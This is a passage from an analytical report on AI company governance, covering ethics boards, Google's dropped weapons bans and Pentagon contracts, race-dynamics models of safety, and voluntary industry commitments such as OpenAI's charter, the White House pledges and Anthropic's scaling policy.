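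The advice was valuable because Axon supplied so many police departments that one decision kept face recognition off a large number of cameras. Axon also gave up fairly little by accepting it. The company had no face-recognition product for its cameras on the market, so it lost only possible future sales, and a wrongful arrest caused by such a product would have hurt its business. The decision also brought Axon some of the best publicity any ethics board has produced.

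Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, wanted to sell a drone armed with a Taser. In the spring of 2022 Axon's ethics board voted eight to four against even a limited trial with police. On May 24th a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later, although board members had urged the company to hold back, Smith announced that Axon would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings, a much broader plan than the one the board had rejected.

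Nine of the board's twelve members resigned. At about the same time, Smith said he was pausing the project and that he had meant the announcement to start a conversation. The effect of the resignations is hard to separate from that of the general outcry, but the departure of three quarters of an ethics board draws public attention that an eight-to-four vote in a private meeting does not. Members can resign only once, however, and those who do can no longer see from the inside what the company does next.

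Even the board's advice on face recognition held only for a time. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras that could recognise some 7,000 people on a watch list. Smith described the test as early field research, not a product launch. Barry Friedman, the law professor who had led the former board, worried that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate. Axon had not strictly broken its word, because in 2019 both the board and the company had left room for the technology to improve. But the board members who had judged it unready were no longer advising Axon on whether it had improved enough.

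### A committee of Microsoft employees

Aether stands for AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research. It brought together researchers, engineers and lawyers from across Microsoft to advise the company's senior leaders, who made the decisions. Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who had helped organise the Puerto Rico conference, was one of Aether's founders.

In April 2018, according to GeekWire, Horvitz told an audience at Carnegie Mellon University that "significant sales have been cut off" because of the committee's advice. In other cases, he said, Microsoft had written limits into the contract, such as a ban on using its software for face recognition. If he was right, Aether stopped more business than the other three panels combined, even though none of its members was independent.

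Horvitz named no customers and gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell what "significant" meant or whether Microsoft would otherwise have made the sales. He was also speaking for a committee he had helped create. Some support for his claim came a year later, when Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a conference at Stanford that the company had refused to supply face recognition to a California police force that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers stopped, according to Reuters. Smith said the software would have misidentified women and people from minorities too often. His account shows that Microsoft did turn away business, but not that Aether was the reason.

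An internal committee has a practical advantage over a panel of outsiders because its members, who are already bound to keep the company's secrets, can hear about a contract before anyone signs it and discuss it freely. DeepMind had chosen not to bind its health reviewers to secrecy, so it could not tell them what Alphabet was planning. The same secrecy is also a drawback. If Microsoft's leaders overrule Aether, its members can't publish a report about it, and nobody outside would notice if the committee stopped giving advice.

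### What ethics staff told researchers

Companies seldom disclose how they treat internal advice, so much of the evidence comes from interviews with the people who give it. Jake Metcalf, a researcher at the think tank Data & Society and a critic of Google's council, told MIT Technology Review that companies use "ethics" to mean both the daily work of finding and reducing harm, such as testing software for bias, and deciding whether a product should exist at all. He said companies are amenable to the first but "terrified" of the second.

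Metcalf, Moss and boyd had reached a similar view in *Owning Ethics* (2019), for which they interviewed people in Silicon Valley whom they call "ethics owners", because each was responsible for ethics across a company but had no power over its products. They found that the companies fitted ethics into three beliefs they already held: that talented people can work out the right answer for themselves, that technical problems have technical solutions, and that the market decides what is possible. Ethics owners who wanted to be heard had to present their work in those terms. The companies welcomed checklists but not arguments for abandoning profitable products.

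*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin, Smart and colleagues, 2023) drew on 25 interviews with people doing this kind of work and described three obstacles. Companies organise their work around product launches, so raising a concern means delaying one. They reward what they can measure, and prevented harms are hard to measure. They also reorganise often, so a product team may be disbanded after an ethics specialist has spent a year winning its trust. As a result, people who raised problems took a personal risk, and those from marginalised groups felt it most.

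Microsoft is an example of the third obstacle. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that the company had laid off the last members of its ethics and society team, which helped designers apply its AI principles. A reorganisation had already cut the team from about 30 people in 2020 to seven. Microsoft kept Aether and a separate office that writes its rules on AI, but it lost the ethics staff who worked most closely on its products.

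The finding about personal risk also fits a case at Google. Meredith Whittaker, who ran a research group there, had supported the campaign against the council. According to the AI Now Institute, which she co-founded, she said afterwards that managers had told her she must abandon her work on AI ethics to stay at the company. Google denied retaliating against her.

*Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang, Cramer and colleagues, 2021) draws on 26 interviews at 19 organisations on four continents. Most interviewees said their employers acted on AI ethics only under outside pressure, such as bad press. This is evidence in favour of vocal outsiders and against Brin's position. A company may ignore an employee's concern until an outsider raises it publicly.

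Companies do consult outsiders, but often not for the reasons that guidance on responsible AI recommends. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared 56 guidance documents with what companies actually do, using a survey of 130 people who work on AI and ten interviews. The guidance recommends involving affected people to share power and foresee harm, but the companies mostly did so to please customers and comply with regulations. At DeepMind Health, the reviewers reported in 2018 that patient volunteers felt valued but were not always sure what they were there to do.

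All these samples are small, and the people in them chose to talk. Someone frustrated in their job may be more willing to give an interview than someone whose advice the company follows, and the researchers could rarely check an account against the company's records. One of the four researchers behind *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* worked at Google, which probably helped with access but is also a reason to treat the findings with care. The interviews are good evidence of how advice gets lost inside a company, but they can't show how often this happens. That would require a list of the products and sales that ethics staff opposed and what became of each, and no company has published one.

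## Published principles and bans on certain uses

When a company publishes rules for itself, outsiders can check its products and contracts against them, even if they never hear what its ethics staff advised. Bans on specific uses are easier to check than broad principles. A company and its critics may honestly disagree about whether a product satisfies a principle such as "be fair", because the principle needs interpretation. A ban such as "no weapons" rules out an entire kind of work, so a single leaked contract can show that the company has broken it.

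Banning certain uses usually costs a company more than publishing principles, because the company gives up business before it knows what that business will be worth. Google published both principles and bans in 2018. It had already accepted a broader ban in 2014, when it bought DeepMind.

### Project Maven and the four bans

Google was a partner in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage to help choose targets. Thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking Sundar Pichai to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the following month, as Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Google then confirmed it would not renew the contract. Days later, on June 7th, Pichai published the company's AI principles, according to AP.

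He set out seven aims, such as being "socially beneficial" and avoiding unfair bias, and called them "concrete standards" that would affect business decisions. Google also listed four kinds of AI that it would not "design or deploy":

- Technologies likely to cause overall harm. Where there was a material risk, Google would proceed only if the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks".
- Weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" injury.
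- Technologies for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".
- Technologies whose purpose goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Of Google's four bans, only the second, on technology that directly facilitates injury, restricts the company much. The first lets Google go ahead with a risky project whenever it judges the benefits large enough, and the last two depend on norms that governments dispute and Google did not spell out. Even the second is open to interpretation, and Google could perhaps have argued that it allowed Maven. Software that picks out vehicles in drone footage injures nobody by itself, and whether it "directly" facilitates injury depends on how many people and decisions come between the software and the missile.

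Pichai did not mention Maven or the petition in his post. He wrote that a leader in AI had a deep responsibility to get such questions right, and that Google had promised in 2004 to take the long view even if that meant short-term tradeoffs. The timing suggests that he also wanted to end a staff revolt. He gave up as little as he could, since Google would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and would look for more such work.

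The bans did limit Google's business. Later in 2018 it withdrew from the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon contract. Alex Turner, who resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026, credits the principles for the withdrawal in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), a longer account of his campaign. At the time, however, Google said both that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked government certifications that parts of the contract required. If it doubted that it could win without them, it gave up little by withdrawing.

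### The removal in February 2025

Google's website still listed the four bans on January 30th, 2025, according to *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, a Washington Post report (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025). Google had removed them by February 4th. That day Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, announced three new tenets in Google's *Responsible AI*: "Bold Innovation", responsible development and "Collaborative Progress". They did not mention that Google was deleting its promises on weapons and surveillance.

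They gave three main reasons for updating the principles. AI had grown from a research topic into a technology that billions of people used. Governments and international bodies had since published common standards that companies could follow. Finally, they argued that democracies should win the global competition for leadership in AI, with help from companies that shared their values and would support national security.

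The first reason would justify rewriting almost anything. The second would justify dropping a ban on weapons only if the common standards contained a similar ban, and the two men didn't cite one. The third directly concerns military work.

Hassabis expanded on Google's decision to remove the ban the following week in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He said Western democratic values were under threat and that Google was "duty bound" to help where it was "uniquely suited", such as in defending against cyber and biological attacks that used AI. He also argued that many companies now offered language models and that much of the technology had become a commodity. These points are in tension, because Google's refusal does little harm to democracy if the Pentagon can buy the same technology elsewhere, and still limits what the military can do if it can't.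 Hassabis could answer that Google's general models are replaceable while its expertise in defence against cyberattacks is not, but that would justify a narrow exception better than removing the whole ban.

Human Rights Watch (2025) expected Google's change to its AI principles to produce "a race to the bottom". EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, complained in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that Google had gone back on a promise it made in response to the outcry over Maven.

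Hassabis told Axios, "We're the same people who we were yesterday," and said in TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* that nothing had changed about the principles. Turner replied that Hassabis could not both remove prohibitions and leave the principles unchanged.

The two texts support Turner on the main point, though not entirely. In 2025 Google kept the test of whether benefits substantially outweigh risks, which came from the first ban, and a promise to respect international law and human rights, which came from the fourth. It dropped the bans on weapons and surveillance. The weapons ban had been valuable because it did not depend on weighing each project on its merits, though someone who thought Google had always worked that way could see the new version as a tidier statement of the old policy. As Turner puts it, people commit to a principle in advance so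 that they can't talk themselves out of it later.

Google changed its rules before it signed the contracts that caused the next revolt, so nobody could accuse it of breaking a ban still in force. A picture caption in Weatherbed's article for The Verge made the same point, that a company can't break promises it has rescinded. In its responsible AI report for the following year, Google said the updated principles still guided its work (Google, 2026).

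### What Google sold to the Pentagon

*Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI to develop AI for national security. Each contract was worth up to $200 million. The news site The Intercept sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) found that the companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses ranged from logistics to "warfighting", and all four contracts provided for the companies and the Pentagon to share information.

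In its February 2025 announcement, Google said it would consider whether a project needed "bespoke research and development" or relied on widely available technology. A contract to build military prototypes sounds more like bespoke research and development.

Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that AI companies allow their models to be used for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The government labelled it a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic challenged the label in court. OpenAI and xAI signed agreements with the Pentagon. On April 27th more than 580 Google employees urged Sundar Pichai, the company's chief executive, to refuse, according to The Next Web, but Google signed the same day. A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had amended its existing contract (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military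 Work*, 2026). Google said in a statement that it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" supporting national security (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, Washington Examiner, 2026).

The contract repeats some of the language of the old bans but lacks their force. It states that Google's AI "is not intended for" and "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), experts said that these words place no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, added that Google has to remove any safety filter in the model that stops the government from doing something lawful. He thought OpenAI's contract gave a firmer guarantee on some kinds of surveillance, but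 OpenAI had published less of its contract, and the unpublished parts might weaken that guarantee.

In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by The Next Web. Turner, who is largely critical of the company's governance, concedes that its review can sometimes stop a contract.

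Google therefore seems to have kept, in practice, something close to its 2018 ban on weapons. A drone swarm may well have injury as its "principal purpose", but a general-purpose model such as Gemini does not, so on a strict reading Google might have been able to sign the April contract without changing its old principles. Critics could have pointed to the word "implementation" and argued that a model becomes a weapon when an army uses it as one. The ban was written when engineers built most AI for a particular task, and it was poorly suited to a product that a customer can use for nearly anything.

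Turner's best objection to the contract applies equally to the test that replaced the bans. Google promises to check that benefits outweigh harms, but it can't if it doesn't know what the military is doing with Gemini on a classified network. To address part of this problem, he had given the company a 25-page proposal under which Google's chief scientist would appoint a seven-member body to review contracts, with two seats for the division that sells them. Executives could have overruled the body, but they would have had to report doing so each year to all of the company's AI staff. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy officials evaluate the plan, but Turner says they never did.

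### DeepMind's broader ban

DeepMind's founders had asked for a broader ban than Google promised in 2018. Turner quotes Hassabis as saying that, under the terms of the 2014 sale, "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". Those terms would have excluded even the search-and-rescue work that Pichai wanted to keep.

In 2018 DeepMind, its three founders and Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist, also signed a pledge organised by the Future of Life Institute. They promised not to take part in or support the "development, manufacture, trade, or use of lethal autonomous weapons".

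| Rule | What it rules out | Who can enforce it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's sale terms, 2014 | Any military or intelligence use | Unknown, since the contract is secret | Google sells DeepMind's models to the Pentagon |
| Google's bans, 2018 | Weapons and some surveillance | Google | Google deleted them in 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute pledge, 2018 | Support for lethal autonomous weapons | Only those who signed | Turner thinks Google has broken it |
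| Pentagon contract, 2026 | Nothing, though it advises against two uses | Nobody | Google signed it in April 2026 |

Neither company has published the sale contract, so outsiders can't tell whether the military ban expired, the two sides agreed to end it, or Google ignored it. In 2025, TIME's interviewer told Hassabis that militaries, including those of America and Israel, were buying DeepMind's technology, and asked whether he had compromised. He answered, "No, I don't think so," and said that the world had become much more dangerous and that DeepMind needed to work with governments. He told Axios that he still opposes lethal autonomous weapons, but that "some countries are building them".

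The ban became much more restrictive for Google after the sale. In 2014 DeepMind had software that played video games, and Google gave up almost nothing by promising to keep it from the armed forces. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, and the combined unit builds Gemini. Since then, a ban on military use of anything "coming out of DeepMind" would have covered Google's most important AI product. Founders can win a broad ban early because the buyer doesn't expect it to matter, but once it does, the buyer has a strong reason to drop it.

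### Whether principles change decisions

Google was one of many organisations to publish principles in these years. In *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents from companies, governments, professional bodies and others, and identified 11 broad principles in them. No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

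The agreement was mostly in wording, and the researchers found large differences in what the organisations meant by each principle, why they thought it mattered and how they proposed to apply it. The numbers depend partly on how the three researchers grouped similar terms, and the researchers could include only documents in languages they read. They studied what organisations had written and did not check whether anyone behaved differently as a result.

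McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested that more directly in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short stories, each ending in an ethical decision. They told some participants to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, and used the others as a control group. They found no effect from the code on the decisions of either students or professionals.

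Critics of principles often cite this result. It is good evidence that reading a code once does not transform a person's judgment, but it can't rule out a modest effect. If a decision is yes or no, half the control group decides well, and the 168 participants are split evenly, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of about 20 percentage points in that decision. It would often miss a smaller improvement that a company would still value, such as one better decision in ten.

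The participants also made imaginary decisions, without a boss to resist or colleagues to back them up. A code may work mainly by helping someone who already objects to a project win the argument, which a questionnaire that people answer alone can't test. The ACM's code also consists mostly of general principles, so the experiment is better evidence about Google's seven aims than about its ban on weapons, since a ban can work without improving anyone's judgment as long as someone with authority refuses the contract.

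Google's history is a rough test of how a ban affects a company. While the bans were in force, Google withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion military contract. Five months after deleting them, it accepted a contract to build military prototypes, and 14 months after deleting them, it agreed to "any lawful government purpose". But much else changed between 2018 and 2026, including the technology, the government and what Google's competitors were selling. Google may also have deleted the bans because it had already decided to seek such work, in which case the deletion did not cause the change in policy.

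### The charge of ethics washing

Ben Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, warned that companies could offer ethics as a substitute for law. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, sat on the group of 52 experts that wrote AI guidelines for the European Commission, and worked on a list of "red lines" that included lethal autonomous weapons. In *Ethics Washing Made in Europe* (2019), Metzinger writes that other members insisted on removing the phrase "red lines", and that the final text referred only to "critical concerns". He thinks industry encourages debates about ethics to delay effective regulation.

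Put together, their case has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies publish ethical principles when staff, the public or lawmakers are pressing them to change.
2. The companies write the principles themselves and outsiders can't enforce them, so they cost little.
3. The promises ease the pressure, and lawmakers put off binding rules.
4. Once the pressure has eased, companies can reinterpret the promises or drop them.
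5. So the public ends up with less protection than if the companies had promised nothing.

The first premise fits Google in 2018 very well. The second is right about enforcement but only half right about cost, because Google gave up contracts. The fourth also fits, although Google took almost seven years to drop its bans.

The third premise is much harder to support in Google's case. The company's principles may have calmed its staff, but there is little sign that they dissuaded Congress from restricting military AI. The American government was Google's customer, and by 2026 it was punishing Anthropic for insisting on limits. Without the third premise, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a ban that lasts seven years protects people better than no ban. Metzinger's European case fits the premise better, since he was helping to advise a body that proposes laws. Even there, the delay was not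 permanent. In 2024 the European Union passed an AI law that prohibits some uses, though it exempts military systems.

Elettra Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that companies misuse ethics but objects to critics who therefore dismiss ethics altogether. She argues that moral reasoning also lets people explain what is wrong with a company's conduct or with a law. She defends moral philosophy more than corporate principles, and her argument is compatible with thinking that Google's principles were worthless.

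A more practical defence is that staff and critics can hold a company to its public commitments. Google's case partly supports this. Google had listed its four bans separately, so reporters could show within a day that they had been removed. Turner planned to quote the weapons pledge to Dean over lunch, and he did persuade Dean to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic. Staff had also got Google to abandon Maven in 2018. According to a New York Times report that Turner quotes, Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on the company in March 2026, after the bans had gone, partly because it had abandoned Maven and might back out again.

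A Google director resigned over the Pentagon contracts in June, according to *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left DeepMind in October over its existing military work, not "speculative fears of an AI apocalypse", according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). By then Google was one of eight companies with agreements covering the Pentagon's classified networks, according to *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026). Dean announced his departure on August 5th, the day Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman. Fortune (2026) reports "a bruising internal fight over defense contracts" before those changes, but Turner concedes that no public information ties Dean's exit to the Pentagon deal.

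None of this changed the contract. Google's employees had won in 2018 without a published ban to cite, but they lost in 2026 even though they could cite the old bans, the weapons pledge and years of executives' statements. Their bargaining power had fallen in the meantime. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that after Maven the company had shut down many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organise. About 1,000 people eventually signed the 2026 letter, and some of their colleagues had never heard of it. Pichai had also just seen what happened to the one company that refused similar terms, and he could point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted them.

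## Promises about and among competitors

Google could point to competitors that had accepted the Pentagon's terms, and rivals can weaken the case for safety measures in the same way. A company that delays a model by three months for extra tests bears the whole cost of the delay, and the public gains little if a less careful rival releases a similar model in the second month.

When Altman argued for founding OpenAI, he assumed there would be a race to build advanced AI and proposed to enter it. From 2016 onwards, developers also made promises meant to keep the race from becoming dangerous. Some concerned how developers would treat one another. Others were made by a single company, which could realistically keep them only if its rivals did something similar.

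### How a race makes careful companies careless

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out the problem as a game. Several teams are racing to build the first powerful AI:

- Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.
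- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger *μ* is, the more skill matters and the less a team gains by skimping on precautions.

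Suppose two companies have *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, and neither knows how capable either of them is. If both choose complete safety, nothing goes wrong and each has a 50% chance of winning.

Now one company cuts its safety to 0.8. Its score rises by 0.2, which raises its chance of winning from 50% to 68%. Its AI works only 80% of the time, but its chance of success is still 0.8 × 68%, or about 54%, up from 50%. Its rival's chance has fallen to 32%, which gives the rival good reason to cut its own safety. Both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where a further cut would lose as much in safety as it gained in speed. Each again wins half the time, but the winner causes a disaster half the time, so each company's chance of success is 25%, half of what it was when both were careful.

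In general, *n* teams that know nobody's capability settle at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that comes to 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for *μ* = 1:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
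| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, more teams make a disaster more likely, and less enmity between them makes it less likely. Knowledge of the teams' capabilities also raises the risk. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a team that knows a rival is just behind can't take many precautions without losing its lead. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a team that is barely ahead takes hardly any precautions.

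The percentages are illustrations, since nobody has measured *μ* or *e* for real companies. The race also has a single finish line, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Real companies release one model after another, and a company that comes second can still do a lot of harm. But the main result doesn't depend on anyone being reckless or wicked. Both companies in the example would prefer that both be completely safe, but neither can achieve that alone.

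### When it pays to cooperate

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), OpenAI researchers Askell, Brundage and Hadfield asked what could change that result. They pointed out that drug companies also gain from being first but don't compete by abandoning safety tests. This is probably because regulators, courts and customers make unsafe products expensive. AI companies had weaker incentives to make their products safe, because buyers could not judge how safe a system was and much of the harm might fall on people who never bought it.

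Their analysis uses a simple choice between cooperating, which means keeping up an acceptable level of safety, and defecting. Suppose the two companies in the example can choose only complete safety or a level of 0.5. A company's chance of success is then:

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 50% | 12.5% |
| Company cuts to 0.5 | 43.75% | 25% |

If the company thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, it does better to be careful when 50*p* + 12.5(1 − *p*) is greater than 43.75*p* + 25(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above two thirds. With the same technology and the same goals, two companies will both be careful if they trust each other and both cut corners if they don't.

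Askell and colleagues identified five things that make cooperation more likely:

- Each company is more confident that the other will cooperate.
- Both gain more when both are careful.
- A company loses less if it is careful and its rival is not.
- A company gains less by cutting corners while its rival is careful.
- Both lose more when both cut corners.

A fine affects the last two. If the fine for cutting corners is equivalent to losing 10 percentage points whatever the rival does, the bottom row of the table becomes 33.75% and 15%, and the company should be careful as long as *p* is above about 13%. Companies that expect to be fined for cutting corners can therefore be careful with much less trust in each other.

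Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. Askell and colleagues later argued that companies should be more transparent about their intentions and conduct, such as whether they really run the tests they promised. These positions can be compatible, because a company could in principle prove that it is careful without revealing how close it is to AGI. In practice, though, a safety test of a new model often shows both.

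### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In April 2018, two months after Musk left, OpenAI published a charter. Its leaders worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions, so they promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, they would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". They would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

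In the race model, this is about the best promise a company can make. It reduces the number of teams just when the danger is greatest, and a leader that believes the promise can slow down without fearing that OpenAI will overtake it. Armstrong and colleagues had themselves recommended that rival teams merge.

The promise takes effect, however, only if OpenAI reaches three conclusions that it would rather avoid. It must decide that a rival is likely to build AGI within about two years, which is hard to know when companies keep their best work secret. It must also decide that the rival shares its values and takes safety seriously, although OpenAI published no test for either. Finally, it must admit that it is losing. A company that thinks it is ahead, or that its rivals are a bit careless, can keep competing without breaking the promise. The people who would make these judgments own shares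 in OpenAI or work for those who do, so they have a financial reason to be optimistic about the company's chances.

OpenAI also left "assisting" undefined, so it could mean anything from giving safety advice to handing over its staff and computers. The promise seems to have been written with one clear leader in mind, and it doesn't cover the case where two careful rivals are equally close. Nobody outside OpenAI received a right to enforce the promise. For years, Microsoft's veto over mergers was a further obstacle.

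OpenAI's charter came closest to being tested in November 2023. After OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, they approached Dario Amodei about becoming chief executive and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, according to Reuters, and Amodei declined. The directors were looking for a new leader, and nobody reported that they were invoking the charter. But the staff's revolt that week suggests that employees with valuable shares would resist if a board told them to start working for a competitor.

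OpenAI has never announced that a rival has met the condition in its charter. By July 2026 Hassabis was writing that AGI was "probably only a few short years away", which is close to the two years the charter mentions, and OpenAI was still competing with his company. OpenAI would give up far more by keeping the promise now than it would have in 2018, when it was a small nonprofit that might well have lost to Google anyway.

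### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016, and Apple joined a few months later. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind were its first chairs. The companies invited universities, charities and campaign groups to join, and gave outsiders half the board seats.

The Partnership was a forum for discussion whose members endorsed general tenets, such as opposing AI that violates human rights. It could not inspect members' products, fine them or stop a release, and its founders said they did not intend it to lobby governments. In Askell and colleagues' terms, it could make rivals trust each other a little more but did not change the rewards for cutting corners.

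The Partnership on AI produced useful work, but all of it was advice or information that members could ignore. In 2019 it published a report that found serious shortcomings in the software American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2020 it launched a public database of incidents in which AI caused harm. It later wrote guidelines on labelling AI-generated images and on releasing large models.

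Access Now, a digital-rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. It wrote that it had learned from other members but had not found that the Partnership changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted a ban on face recognition that enables mass surveillance, and it did not expect support for one from an organisation that included the companies selling such technology.

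That complaint is partly about numbers and money, but mostly about consensus. A group that needs its largest members' goodwill can easily agree on a database but will find a ban very hard to agree on. The companies still benefited from campaigners' participation, because a joint statement looks more convincing when human-rights groups have helped to write it. Access Now could withdraw its endorsement only by resigning.

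### The White House commitments, and who kept them

On July 21st, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These were the first safety promises the leading developers had made together. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

The companies promised to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect the files that contain their models, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated content, publish what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. None of them promised to slow down. The July version of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any yet released, so a company that stayed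 slightly behind the leaders could have followed it without doing anything new. The September version applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether the 16 signatories had kept their commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. One was whether a company had its models attacked by outside testers as well as by its own staff. They gave a company one point for each indicator that its own published documents showed it had met, and zero for the rest. They counted only documents they could find by the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and news reports.

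The average score was 53% (54% in the conference proceedings version of Wang and colleagues' paper). OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of 30 points), and Apple lowest, with 13% (four points). The six highest scorers, each with at least 60%, were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group on safety: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

The companies did much worse on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights has the model. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

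A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company might have excellent protection against spies and good reason not to disclose it. Some signatories also develop few models of their own and had little to protect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these points, and their scores are better evidence of what the companies disclosed than of how they behaved. The scores also can't show whether the promises made a difference, since OpenAI might have earned most of its 25 points without making any promises.

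But that uncertainty is a serious problem for a pact among rivals. Google can't rely on Meta's promise to protect its weights without a way to check whether Meta does. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, since nobody set up a way to monitor them. They recommend more precise wording, different promises for different kinds of company, and a public report from each signatory, perhaps after six months, on what it had done.

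### Anthropic's promise to pause

Two months after the White House commitments, Anthropic made a much stronger promise on its own. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out a series of safety levels, loosely based on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level described what a model might be able to do, such as help make a biological weapon, and the precautions Anthropic would need. If its models became more powerful before the precautions were ready, Anthropic would pause training until they were.

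Anthropic's policy was a clearer commitment than OpenAI's assist clause because Anthropic tested its own models against its own thresholds and didn't have to admit that a rival was better. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted the next, stricter level of precautions because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. It announced no pause in training under the policy, and it's hard to tell from outside the company whether the policy ever came close to requiring one.

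Even in 2023, Anthropic's promise depended on what its rivals did. The company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a catastrophe by building AI recklessly. A 2024 revision added an exception for a much more ordinary situation, in which another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, reasoning that its models would add little to the total risk. OpenAI added a similar exception to its safety policy in April 2025.

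In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause on its own. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were rushing ahead. Anthropic now promised to match or exceed its rivals' safety efforts and to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. It would delay development if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

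Kaplan's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If Anthropic stops, less careful developers will carry on.
2. They will then set the pace, and Anthropic will lose its influence over safety research and over the rest of the industry.
3. So a pause by Anthropic alone could leave the world less safe.

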